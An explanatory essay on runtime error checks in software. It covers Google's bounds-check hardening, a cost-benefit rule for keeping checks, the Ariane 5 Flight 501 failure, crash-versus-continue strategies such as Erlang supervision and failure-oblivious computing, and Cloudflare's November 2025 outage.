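Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company turned on the checks in libc++ across its server software, including parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube. The checks test every subscript used to read or write an item in a standard C++ list, and test that an optional value is present before it is used. They reduced performance by an average of 0.30% across Google's services. An earlier figure of 0.35% was partly due to one unnecessary check, which Google's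 engineers removed.

The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some of them over ten years old. As programmers fixed these, the rate of segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by a program using memory it isn't allowed to access, fell by 30% across Google's production systems. Google had first turned on the checks in its tests, where it found and fixed hundreds of bugs, and later in its pre-production environments. It then released them to production over several months, starting with a few services. A team that turned on the same checks overnight could expect more crashes than Google had.

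*Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025), quoted by Sutter, reports that only five services at Google opted out of the checks entirely because of reliability or performance. Selective removal was also rare. Google's security team bypassed individual checks in just seven places, where the code was correct but the compiler couldn't determine that.

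On social media, a critic suggested that the 0.3% might look small only because Google's programs waste so much time on other things. Chandler Carruth replied that the figure covers Google's entire main production fleet, and that a few very busy services dominate it, with large teams whose only job is to make those services more efficient. That is a good answer, though it comes from Google. An average can still hide a large slowdown in one service. A service that uses 1% of the company's computing could slow down by 20% and add only 0.2 percentage points to the average.

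Checks made Lemire's loop 200% slower, but the average slowdown at Google was 0.3%. The two results are compatible because Lemire's loop does almost nothing except the copy and the check, whereas a real program also does many other things. If a program spends 0.15% of its time in such a loop, tripling the loop's running time slows the whole program by 0.3%.

The checks also differ. Google's compiler can remove many bounds checks that it can prove unnecessary, but it had no way to prove that the values in Lemire's array were below the limit. Google also uses profile-guided optimisation, which uses records of real runs to determine which parts of the program to make fast. Google says the overhead is minimal even without this.

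Neither figure predicts how much all the assertions in another program will slow it down. SQLite's threefold slowdown is also a whole-program figure, but it covers many checks besides bounds tests. Even 0.3% is a lot of computing for a company of Google's size. A company that runs a million processors would need about 3,000 more to do the same work.

### A rule for deciding

A team can weigh these costs against the harm a check prevents. The calculation needs six quantities:

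- p is the chance, each time the check would run, that the fault occurs.
- U is the loss if the program misses the fault.
- C is the loss if the check catches it, such as the cost of a restart.
- k is the cost of running the check once, including any delay.
- f is the chance of a false alarm each time the check runs.
- A is the loss from one false alarm.

Without the check, the average loss per run is pU. With it, the average loss is pC + k + fA. The check is therefore worth keeping when

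p(U − C) > k + fA

This assumes that the check always catches the fault. If it catches only half of the cases, p should count only those.

The arguments for removal concern different parts of the rule. If a condition is proven, p is zero and any overhead is too much. A busy loop multiplies k by the number of times the check runs, and some checks, such as testing whether a list is sorted, have a large k even when run once. In sipa's case, if halting one node over a bad message means halting them all, C may be larger than U, and the check then does more harm than good however often the fault occurs. Writing to a log instead of halting would reduce C, perhaps enough to justify the check.

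The processor time used by a fast check hardly matters. A check that takes one nanosecond and runs a billion times a day uses one second of processor time a day. If renting a processor costs 3.6 cents an hour, that second costs a thousandth of a cent. Suppose missing a fault costs $10,000 and catching it costs $100, so the check saves $9,900 each time. With no false alarms, the check is worth keeping if the fault occurs more often than once every 2.7 million years or so.

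False alarms can greatly change this calculation. Suppose the assertion is slightly wrong and halts a correct program once every thousand days, again at a cost of $100. That is 10 cents a day, or ten thousand times the cost of the processor time. The fault now has to occur at least once in about 270 years to justify the check. Most programmers would still keep it, but a team that wanted to reduce the cost should correct the assertion before trying to make it faster.

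The answer is much less obvious when a check takes a lot of processor time. Suppose a program does a billion binary searches a day on a list of a million items, and checks before each one that the list is sorted. At half a nanosecond per comparison, each check takes about 500 microseconds (millionths of a second). Together the checks use 500,000 seconds of processor time a day, which costs $5 and keeps nearly six processors busy around the clock. The table leaves out the delay to users and assumes no false alarms and the same saving of $9,900 per fault.

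| How often the fault occurs | Average loss avoided per day | Cost of the check per day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $27 | $5 | Keep |
| Once in 5.4 years | $5 | $5 | No difference |
| Once in 20 years | $1.36 | $5 | Remove |

Two programmers could agree on every cost and still disagree about removing the check, because one expects the fault once a year and the other once in 20 years. A year without the fault would not settle the disagreement, because a fault that occurs once a year on average still does not occur in about 37% of years, and one that occurs once in 20 years does not occur in about 95%. The team would need about 16 years without the fault to be 95% sure that it is rare enough to remove the check.

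The other quantities are easier to estimate than p. A profiler measures k, and past outages give some idea of C and A. U can be very uncertain, especially for a security breach, but a team can at least ask what its customers would lose. Estimates of p for a fault that nobody has seen may differ by a factor of a million, and the programmer who wrote the code is likely to guess low.

The value of p can also change. It can rise when another programmer changes the code or when a team reuses it somewhere new, as happened with Ariane's code after engineers had chosen which variables to protect. It can rise suddenly when an attacker discovers the fault and triggers it on purpose. Google analysed attacks from 2014 to 2023 and found that out-of-bounds access accounted for 40% of the memory-safety faults that attackers had exploited. A low rate of accidental failures is therefore a poor reason to remove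 a bounds check from a program that takes input from strangers.

Sometimes a team can avoid the argument about p by running an expensive check less often. If a bug puts the list out of order, it will probably stay that way until something sorts it again. At a billion searches a day, checking the order before one search in a thousand would reveal the fault within about a tenth of a second. The program might return about a thousand wrong answers before then, but the check would cost half a cent a day instead of $5. If those wrong answers did little harm, the check would be worth keeping even for a fault that occurred once in 5,000 years.

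## Ariane 5: a reused component with an unprotected conversion

An estimate that a fault will never occur holds only for the conditions the engineers had in mind. Engineers on the European Ariane programme judged that one number in their navigation software could not grow too large, and on the Ariane 4 rocket it never did. They reused the software on Ariane 5, which gained speed differently. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course and blew up about 40 seconds after ignition. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, or about $370 million, and a year's delay. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) cited media reports of half a billion dollars.

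### From the launch pad to the explosion

Each of Ariane 5's two navigation units had gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The active unit sent angles and velocities to the on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The second unit ran alongside as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The Inquiry Board reported that the units' design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software.

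Before launch, a unit uses gravity and the Earth's rotation to find which way is down and which way is north. This calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. On Ariane 4 the alignment took 45 minutes or more, so repeating it after a late halt in the countdown could mean missing a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain control after a halt. This feature proved useful once, in 1989.

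Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change something that worked. Sommerville (2004) similarly writes in *Software Engineering Case Studies* that removing it could have introduced new faults. The alignment software therefore ran for about 40 seconds after every lift-off. Its results were meaningless by then because it treated the rocket's movements as sensor errors.

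One of these results was the horizontal bias (BH), which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off BH became too large for a 16-bit integer. The times below are measured from the command to ignite the main engine.

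| Seconds after ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| -3 | Both navigation units enter flight mode and continue the alignment |
| About 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit stops |
| About 36.75 | The active unit stops |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment would have ended |

As the active unit stopped, it sent a diagnostic pattern in place of some of its readings, and the on-board computer used the pattern as flight data. The computer then swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a large deviation from the rocket's path that had not happened. The rocket turned until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. The self-destruct system then destroyed the rocket, as it was designed to do.

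Searchers recovered both navigation units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the failure from the units' memory. They also reproduced the failure by running the unit's software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory. People later disagreed about which mistake had caused the failure, but nobody in that dispute seriously questioned this sequence of events.

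### Four variables protected, three left

The engineers had set a target for the navigation unit's software to use at most 80% of the processor's time. Sommerville explains that they wanted spare capacity for dependability. The limit discouraged them from adding checks, but it was also a safety measure, because a navigation computer that falls behind sends its data late.

The engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversions might overflow. They protected four but left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board stressed that partners at several contractual levels had agreed to this decision.

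Jézéquel and Meyer defend the decision by arguing that an engineer who has proved that a condition cannot happen is "entitled not to check for it". They add that the analysis was right for Ariane 4. Its conclusion was right, since BH could not overflow on that rocket's trajectory. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the engineers had not fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. The engineers were therefore right about Ariane 4 without having the proof that Jézéquel and Meyer's defence requires.

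It is hard to say how much processor time they saved, because the board's report gives neither the computer's actual workload nor the time needed to protect a variable. The unit worked in cycles of one millisecond, so the 80% workload target left 200 microseconds of each cycle free. If a range test took 2 microseconds, testing all three remaining variables in every cycle would have used 0.6% of the processor's time. That would have exceeded the target only if the workload was already above 79.4%.

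The engineers could have saved more processor time by stopping the alignment at lift-off, since nobody needed it in flight. BH would then have needed no protection, because the program would have converted it only before lift-off, when the rocket stands still and BH stays small. Instead, they kept the alignment running and left the conversion of BH unprotected to save time.

Le Lann suggests another way to stay within the target, by having the on-board computer check the values it received from the navigation units. Such checks might have stopped the computer from steering by diagnostic data, but they could not have prevented the failure, because the conversion took place inside the navigation unit, which had shut down before there was anything to check.

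### The error was detected

Overflow checking was on in Ariane 5's navigation software, which was written in Ada, and the bad conversion raised an exception called an Operand Error. The conversion lacked a local handler that could have dealt with that error and let the program continue. The title of *How would Ariane 5 have behaved if overflow checking were not turned off?* (2011), a discussion among Ada programmers, makes the common mistake of assuming that checking was off.

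Because the conversion had no handler of its own, a general rule applied. After any exception, the specification required the unit to report the failure, store the details in permanent memory and stop its processor. Jézéquel and Meyer are therefore misleading when they write that the exception suffered "the usual fate of uncaught exceptions" and crashed the on-board computers. The navigation units stopped because their specification required it, and the on-board computer kept running. The engineers had kept both the error detection and the shutdown response but had left out a milder response, so the units shut down.

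Stopping was sensible for the failures the designers had in mind. As Niklas Holsti pointed out in the 2011 discussion, if a hardware fault or electrical noise causes an overflow in one computer, the mission continues with the other. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only such random hardware failures. Its engineers treated software as correct until it was shown to be at fault, and the board recommended that they instead assume it is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

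Because the backup was an exact copy, both units made the same calculation from the same motion and overflowed at almost the same time. If each unit had a random hardware failure once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that the second would fail by coincidence within 0.05 seconds of the first would be about one in 700 million. Two failures so close together almost certainly have a common cause, and they leave no healthy unit to take over. But the shutdown rule applied whether or not the other unit was still working.

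The units also could not be restarted, because recalculating the rocket's attitude in flight is difficult. The rule therefore permanently shut down two units with working hardware.

### What the tests and reviews missed

The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements and specification. The unit's tests covered environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. Engineers could have done so by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding artificial accelerometer signals into its electronics, since a test bench can't reproduce a rocket's accelerations. The Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

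Engineers had another opportunity to find the fault when they simulated complete flights on the ground. In these closed-loop tests, the on-board computer's commands changed the simulated rocket's path, which in turn changed the computer's readings. The original plan was to include real navigation units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but in 1992 the engineers decided to use software models instead. They believed that the unit's own tests had already qualified it, and that artificial signals would be too imprecise to test the rocket's guidance. They also needed models to simulate equipment failures, and the simulator worked in steps of 6 milliseconds while the real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond.

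The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the engineers should have given up some precision to test the whole system. A software model is a poor substitute for the real unit in such a test, because its builders can include only the behaviour they know about, and nobody knew the unit would shut down.

Reviewers could have found the problem on paper, but the source code did not explain why three variables were unprotected. The reasoning was somewhere in a large body of documents and, in the board's view, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately". The unit's specification also did not state the limits imposed by its implementation. The board wanted such limits declared for every mission-critical device. Someone could then have compared the limit on BH with Ariane 5's trajectory.

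An ordinary Ariane 5 launch was enough to trigger the fault, so a test that simulated one would have reliably found it.

### The board's recommendations

*The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, lists 14 changes, most of which would help engineers find such a fault before launch. For example, it recommends that specifications and test requirements include trajectory data, that reviewers identify every assumption the code makes about the values it receives, and that engineers run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible before any mission.

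Recommendation R1 is to switch off the alignment immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function during flight "unless it is needed". R3 is to never let any sensor, including the navigation unit, stop sending "best-effort data". R1 would have prevented this overflow. R3 applies whatever caused the exception, so it also covers errors that nobody has found yet.

R3 is harder to put into practice. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"*, notes that the board did not say how the unit should calculate its best estimates. He also warns that sending such estimates could have hidden the random hardware faults that the original design was meant to catch. If a unit with a damaged gyroscope keeps sending data without warning, the on-board computer may use that data even though the other unit is healthy. If the damaged unit marked its data as doubtful,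 the computer could prefer the healthy unit and would still have data to steer by if both units were faulty.

### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Bertrand Meyer's company developed Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts. In their article about the failure, Jézéquel and Meyer rejected several explanations, including bad management, the Ada language and inadequate testing. They blamed engineers for reusing a module that did not state what it required. In Eiffel, the module's programmer could have written the requirement `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` into the conversion routine, and tools would have copied it into the documentation. The web version of the article concludes, "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly!" On whether this approach would have avoided the crash, they answered "probably yes".

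They expected the contract to help mainly before the flight, when a competent team would have checked that every call met it. They thought the engineers would probably have switched off the runtime check for the flight to save processor time. Leaving it on would not by itself have saved the rocket, because a violated contract raises an exception and the specification required the processor to stop after any exception. Both units would have shut down just before the conversion instead of during it.

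Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for fighter aircraft since 1984, doubted that the contract would have helped even in a review before the flight. He argued that five things had to go right for reviewers to find the fault: someone had to write the contract correctly, and the reviewers had to have the expertise to see the problem, read the code and not just other documents, pick out this contract from many others, and have the necessary information about Ariane 5. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only 33% of the time. Each would need a chance of about 87% to justify saying that reviewers would "probably" have found the fault.

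The steps are not really independent, because a company that insists on contracts will probably also insist that reviewers read them. This makes the argument weaker than the multiplication suggests. The last step is the most serious obstacle. Since the partners had left the trajectory out of the specification, the supplier's reviewers would have had no Ariane 5 figure to compare with the limit. A prominent contract might have led one of them to ask for that figure. But engineers had already examined BH as one of seven risky variables, and apparently none had asked for even the Ariane 4 figures.

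Writing the contract correctly is also harder than it looks. In the web version of the article, the sample routine receives an integer. Garlington points out that the overflow happened during the conversion from floating point to integer, so it would have occurred before the program tested this contract. The printed version correctly uses a floating-point number. Neither version sets a lower limit, so a large negative number would satisfy the contract and then overflow. This is less serious because BH should never be negative, but the example is still incomplete, even though it was written to catch a known bug.

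Tests with contracts switched on would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory too, because Ariane 4 data would never have violated the contract. With that trajectory, the unit would have shut down during the test with or without a contract, and testers could hardly have missed it. Garlington also worried about switching contracts on for testing and off for flight, because the extra code changes a program's timing and can hide faults that depend on the order of events. He had documented Ada compilers that produced incorrect code only when programmers suppressed exceptions. Hoare had warned about this kind of mismatch between test and production.

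Jézéquel replied that the article had not claimed as much as Garlington thought. He wrote that contracts alone were neither sufficient nor necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. In a newsgroup message of 15 August 1997, Meyer said it would be "silly" to claim that contracts were the only method that could have found the flaw. This is hard to reconcile with a message from two days earlier, in which Garlington quoted Meyer as calling contracts "a necessary condition to avoid more Ariane-like failures".

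The board's findings support Jézéquel's modest version, because a declared limit would have given engineers something to check against the new trajectory, but not the claim that Eiffel or its contracts were needed. The management writer Tom DeMarco went further than either Jézéquel or Meyer in a letter they reprinted, writing that almost no other defence was likely to catch the problem. The board believed that an ordinary test with realistic data would have caught it. As Dewar remarked, almost any extra care in this area, including a systematic code review, would have caught it.

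Contracts that a program can test still have some merit. Ted Velkoff, who contributed to the same page as Dewar, had written contracts by hand as comments in about 8,000 lines of Ada and C++, with separate code to test some of them. The approach worked, but he guessed that only a fifth of programmers would tolerate the tedium. He also expected programmers to write contracts more carefully when a tool could easily test them. This is one programmer's experience on a small project, so it is weak evidence about rocket software.

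### Requirements, system design and identical backups

The failure can also be described as a requirements error. The navigation software met its specification, which kept the old rocket's alignment period and left out the new rocket's trajectory, so better programming would not necessarily have helped. The remedy would be to compare a component's requirements with its new mission and then test the whole system. Much of the board's report supports this view, since the board attributed the lack of a test to the lack of trajectory data. But the board also found design errors in the software, and stopping the processor after any exception was a poor decision regardless of the trajectory.

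Le Lann, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, denied that the software engineers had made any relevant mistake. He argued that physics determines how large BH can become, and that the system engineers should have worked out its range. If a chip with the same 16-bit limit had done the conversion, the rocket would have failed in the same way. He is right that the programmers needed to know the range, but his argument does less to excuse the decision to leave the conversion unprotected without knowing it. The board attributed that decision to partners at several levels.

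His analysis of the backups is more useful. To survive the failure of any f units, a system needs f + 1 units if a failed unit falls silent. If a failed unit may send wrong data, the system needs 2f + 1, so that the working units can outvote it. Surviving one failure therefore takes two units in the first case and three in the second. Ariane 5 had two, although a failing unit could send diagnostic data that the on-board computer treated as readings.

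Le Lann acknowledges that a third identical unit would not have saved this flight, because it would have overflowed too. Both formulas assume that no single fault can make all the units fail. Engineers who cannot prove that their design is correct therefore need backups that differ from one another, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even these can share mistakes. The board warned that losing a software function was hazardous because both units ran the same software, so Le Lann is unfair to accuse it of ignoring this problem.

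These explanations are more compatible than their authors suggest. With a contract, a complete requirements document or a proper system design, someone would have had to compare the 16-bit limit with Ariane 5's trajectory. A team that drops a check to save processor time can make that comparison easier by recording next to the code why the check is safe to omit. The next team would have known what to recheck from "BH stays below 32,767 on an Ariane 4 trajectory", but not from "BH has a large margin of safety", which would have seemed equally true of Ariane 5.

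### If nothing had detected the overflow

The rocket might have survived if the navigation units had not detected the overflow. The conversion would have produced a wrong 16-bit number, and the alignment software would have kept calculating useless results for about ten more seconds before it stopped. Meanwhile, each unit would have kept measuring the rocket's attitude and velocity. This assumes that nothing needed for steering used BH.

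That assumption is probably correct. The board stated that the alignment served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the same software routinely treated the rocket's motion as sensor errors for part of the flight, and those rockets flew well enough for engineers to reuse it. If steering had depended on the alignment's results, someone would presumably have noticed steering problems on those flights.

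Le Lann disagrees and states that the unit sent BH to the on-board computer, which used it to determine the nozzle commands. But he based his analysis on the board's report, which does not include this claim. Garlington also suspected that the software converted BH to send it to other systems, because engineers often use 16-bit integers for that purpose. Another system could have received BH without using it to steer, but a wildly wrong number might still have caused trouble that ordinary useless numbers had not. The board described simulations that reproduced the shutdown but none in which the software ignored the overflow, so the question remains open.

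If the assumption is correct, detecting the error did more harm than missing it would have done. In the rule for deciding whether to keep a check, C (the loss when the check catches the fault) was an entire rocket, and U (the loss when it misses the fault) was close to zero. Dewar had made the general point with the example of an airliner's computer that miscalculates when to start the film. If the error goes undetected, passengers see the film a little early. If it raises an unhandled exception, it may shut down the whole passenger system, including the reading lights.

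But switching off error detection throughout the unit would have let harmful errors through along with harmless ones. After a real hardware fault, the unit could have kept sending wrong data while its healthy backup went unused. Robert Duff (2011) said that quietly terminating the failed part of the software might have worked, but that its success would have been "purely accidental". The table compares four designs, assuming that nothing else used BH.

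| Design | Hardware fault raises an exception in one unit | Overflow of BH in both units |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the processor after any exception (as built) | The other unit takes over | Both units stop and the rocket is lost |
| Detect no errors | The faulty unit may go on steering the rocket | The flight probably continues |
| Limit BH to 32,767 and keep the general rule | The other unit takes over, unless the fault affects only BH | The flight probably continues |
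| Stop the alignment at lift-off and keep the general rule | The other unit takes over | The conversion no longer runs in flight |

The last two designs give most of the benefit of ignoring the overflow without giving up detection elsewhere. A participant called robin proposed the third, which would have kept the processor running with a number slightly below the true one. Vinzent Hoefler conceded that this might have worked on Ariane 5 but objected that the engineers had designed the system for Ariane 4, where continuing with such a large value would have done no good. Keith Thompson explained that on Ariane 4, an overflow of BH would probably have meant that the hardware was broken. He argued that a rocket that flies on with broken hardware might be more dangerous than one that blows up, for example if everything kept working except the self-destruct mechanism.

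This is a good argument for shutting down one unit when the other is healthy, but a poor one for shutting down both, particularly over a number nobody needs. Thompson's worst case also requires the self-destruct system to fail.

Simon Wright (2011) defended the original decision on different grounds. He argued that the only proper response for a handler on the conversion would have been to shut down the unit and hand over to the other one. That would have happened without a handler, so leaving it out saved processor time without losing anything. On this view, protecting BH would have changed nothing on flight 501, because the handlers would have switched off both units just as the general rule did. The board did not describe what the protection on the other four variables did when a value was too large. Whether protecting BH would have saved the rocket therefore depends on what the handler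 would have been written to do, which the engineers never had to decide.

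## What a program should do when a check fails

A check only detects an error, and the harm that follows depends on what the program does next. But a program can't respond to an error it hasn't detected, which qualifies the view that the choice of response matters more than whether the check is there at all.

If a speed reading fails a range check, a car's computer can stop using speed altogether, restart the sensor's software, carry on with the last good reading, or switch to a cruder speed calculated from satellite positions. Each response suits different conditions.

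| Response | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Stop | Halting is safe, or a healthy unit can take over in time |
| Restart | The cause is unlikely to recur at once, and the component can quickly rebuild the data it needs |
| Continue with a best estimate | A slightly wrong value does little harm and the error will not spread |
| Hand over to a fallback | The fallback does not share the fault and can do enough of the job |

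### Stopping and restarting

A fail-stop design halts a component when it detects an error, so that no wrong value reaches the rest of the system. Something else then has to do the component's work. When Ariane 5's navigation units shut down, no working unit was left to take over.

The rest of the system also has to detect that the component has halted. In his doctoral thesis, Armstrong (2003), who helped create the programming language Erlang, gives an example in which a program stops waiting if a server has not replied within 10 seconds. The time limit is hard to choose, because the program should not stop waiting for a server that is merely slow or keep users waiting for one that has halted.

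Erlang avoids this guesswork. An Erlang program consists of many processes that interact only by sending messages. A worker process does a job, and a supervisor process watches the worker. If the worker fails, Erlang sends the supervisor a message with the reason, and the supervisor can start a new worker. If the supervisor runs on a different computer, it also receives a message when the worker's machine fails.

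Armstrong advises programmers to "let it crash". His example is a program that translates "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, as its specification requires, and then receives "jump". The specification does not cover this case, so any number the programmer chose would be made up. Armstrong does not apply the rule to problems that the programmer foresaw and knows how to fix, such as a missing file. Vinoski adds in *Let It Crash Except When You Shouldn't* that programmers often leave error-handling code incomplete and test it too little, so more error-handling code does not necessarily make a program safer.

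A crash does less damage when the part that crashes is small. Armstrong describes a server that records where people are and has a deliberate bug that makes it divide by zero whenever someone asks for Robert. That request fails and the server logs the reason, but the server keeps its data and correctly answers the next request, about Joe. If small restarts don't work, a system can restart larger and larger parts of itself. *Let some other process fix the error*, a post on an Erlang mailing list, notes that George Candea and Armando Fox at Stanford developed a similar approach for Java programs.

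But restarting doesn't repair the bug. Every request for Robert fails until a programmer corrects the code. In Armstrong's example, he does this without stopping the server. Restarting works best for faults that depend on rare timing or on data that the restart clears.

### Continuing past the error

*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when programs ignore their memory errors. Its compiler added a check to every memory access in a C program. The added code discarded any attempted write outside an array and supplied an invented value for any attempted read outside one.

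Aurora (2006), in *KHB*, gives the invented values as roughly 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 4 and so on. Programs read zero and one most often. The rising numbers are meant to end loops that run until they find a particular value. For example, the file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searched past the end of an array for a slash, which computers store as 47. With this sequence it would find one after 138 reads, but with zeros alone it would search forever.

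The researchers tested five programs with known memory errors: Midnight Commander, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, the web server Apache and the mail-delivery program Sendmail. For each program, they compared a version without checks, one that stopped at the first memory error, and one that continued after errors. The last two detected errors in essentially the same way, so any difference between them came mainly from how they responded to those errors.

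In Pine, a message with many special characters in the sender's name overflowed an array. The version without checks corrupted its memory and crashed. The version that stops when a check fails did so while loading the mailbox, so the user could not read any mail, and restarting did not help because the message was still there. The version that continues after a failed check shortened the name in the list of messages, which had no room for the full name anyway, and displayed it correctly when the user opened the message.

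Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to look for work, so the version that stopped at such errors could not run at all. The version that continued cut off the end of an attacker's overlong address, and Sendmail's ordinary length test then rejected the address. Apache already replaced any of its processes that died, so it stayed available even in the version that stopped. But when the researchers flooded it with bad requests, the version that continued served about 5.7 times as many legitimate ones, because it did not have to keep replacing processes.

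With the checks, Pine took 8.1 times as long to open its compose screen, though this was still only about 3 milliseconds, too short for a user to notice. Sendmail took nearly four times as long to handle messages, and Apache slowed by 3% to 6%.

Rinard and colleagues attribute the good results to the fact that these programs handle one request after another, and an error in one request seldom affects the next. They expected the method to suit scientific calculations less well, because one wrong number can affect the whole result. They also worried that programmers would fix fewer bugs if programs kept running despite them, and suggested banning the method during development.

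*Rx* (Qin, Tucek and colleagues) lists "unsafe speculation on program execution" among the weaknesses of earlier methods for surviving software failures. If a program continues after a failed check by inventing a value, that value is a guess about what the programmer would have accepted. The guess is harmless if it is a truncated name in a list of emails, but not if it is a bank balance.

A reader of Aurora's article, walterh, described how continuing after a failed check could let an attacker in. Suppose a server joins two lists of blocked addresses, one generated automatically and one written by the administrator. An attacker on the administrator's list sends forged traffic that lengthens the automatic list until the combined list overflows. If the server stops, the attacker has only taken it offline, but if it discards the overflow and continues, it loses the administrator's entries and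 the attacker gets in.

Another reader, evgeny, replied that this would be a badly written program and that an unchecked overflow might let the attacker run any code. That is a good argument for continuing after a failed check rather than having no check, but walterh was comparing continuing with stopping.

A program can also continue in more than one way, as *Exhaustive Exploration of the Failure-oblivious Computing Search Space* (2017) emphasises. Rinard and colleagues built another version of their compiler that stored overflowing data elsewhere and returned it when the program read it back, which would have kept the administrator's entries. *Failure Oblivious CHERI* (Li, 2025) revives failure-oblivious computing for CHERI, a processor design that checks memory bounds in hardware. In the basic method it describes, reads outside an array return zeros, which could keep a loop like Midnight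 Commander's from ending.

A best estimate is usually safer than an invented value, but it goes out of date. If a car is braking at 8 metres per second squared, its last good speed reading is wrong by 0.8 metres per second after a tenth of a second and by 8 metres per second after one second. The designer therefore has to decide how long the program may use an estimate and what it should do afterwards. In slides from a talk, Armstrong (2017) recommends that a program that cannot do its intended task should try something simpler. This is the idea behind a fallback, which engineers also use for learned components.

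### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. About 20% of websites use it, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person, and website owners can block visitors based on that score. The model relies on a file of "features", the traits it uses to make its prediction. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

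Cloudflare (2025) reports that at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see the details of some previously hidden tables. The query that built the feature file retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database, so it now also returned the same columns from a second database and added duplicates to the file.

The proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, accepted at most 200 features because it reserved memory for them in advance to save time. It normally used about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it. (The published figures don't quite explain how. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare says the number of rows "more than" doubled.)

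In FL2, the new version of the proxy, a check detected the oversized file and returned an error. The code that received the error used a Rust operation called `unwrap`, which takes the result if there is one and otherwise halts that thread of the program. The proxy had no way to carry on without the new file, so visitors got error pages instead of websites. Removing the check would not have solved the problem, because the proxy would still have had more features than it had reserved memory for.

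Engineers took about three hours to restore most traffic, partly because the symptoms were confusing. The database change was reaching the database's machines gradually, so the file generated every five minutes was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected an attack. At 14:30 they replaced the bad file with an earlier one, and by 17:06 all services were back to normal.

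### What the two proxies show

Cloudflare was still moving customers from an older proxy, FL, to FL2, and both received the bad file. FL reported no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marked the request as likely to come from a bot. Websites that used this score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those that did not use it were unaffected.

Continuing therefore seems to have done less harm than stopping. If, for example, a tenth of the affected traffic went to websites that blocked on the score, continuing would have turned away at most a tenth of the real visitors, rather than all of them, as stopping would have. The engineers used this difference during the outage. At 13:05 they switched two services to an older version of the proxy, which had the same problem but caused less damage.

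The comparison is limited because Cloudflare did not assign customers to the proxies at random and did not report how many real visitors each proxy turned away. Zero was also a particularly bad score to continue with, because it treated everyone as a bot. A score from the previous feature file would have been a much better estimate. A website that blocked visitors based on their scores could lose most of them under either proxy, but FL produced no error to alert Cloudflare.

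The outage also doesn't show that the old proxy was generally more reliable. On 5 December 2025, a different fault at Cloudflare caused errors only for customers who were on the old proxy and used a particular set of security rules, according to TechInformed. Converge Digest reports that the fault affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare announced its first remedies on the day of the November outage, added more a month later in its plan *Code Orange* (2025), and reported in May that the work was complete (Cloudflare, 2026). The table gives estimates of what the main remedies would have changed in November.

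| Remedy | Likely effect on 18 November |
|---|---|
| Check Cloudflare's own configuration files as strictly as users' input | The proxy would have rejected the file, but would still have needed something to use instead |
| Add switches that turn a feature off everywhere | Engineers could have turned off bot scoring once they knew the cause, at about 13:37 instead of 14:30 |
| Limit the resources that error reports use | Faster responses, but no fewer error pages |
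| Release configuration changes gradually | Only a small share of traffic would have met the bad file |
| Use the last good configuration, or let traffic through if there is none | Websites would have stayed up with slightly outdated bot scores |
| Ban `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts | A reviewer would have rejected the faulty code |

Using the last good configuration would probably have helped most, because it works even if nobody knows what is wrong. *Code Orange* identifies two places where the proxy could have handled the failure. The code that read the file could have switched to tested default settings, and the rest of the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot module failed.

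Gradual release limits the damage from faults that no check detects, but it slows the response to new attacks. Cloudflare sent out the feature file quickly because attackers keep changing their tactics, but it has since concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary".

The ban on `unwrap` makes programmers write a response to each error, but they can still write a bad one, such as returning a score of zero, as the old proxy did. Off switches can also fail. According to Converge Digest, the December outage began when a change to a global off switch triggered an old bug in the proxy.

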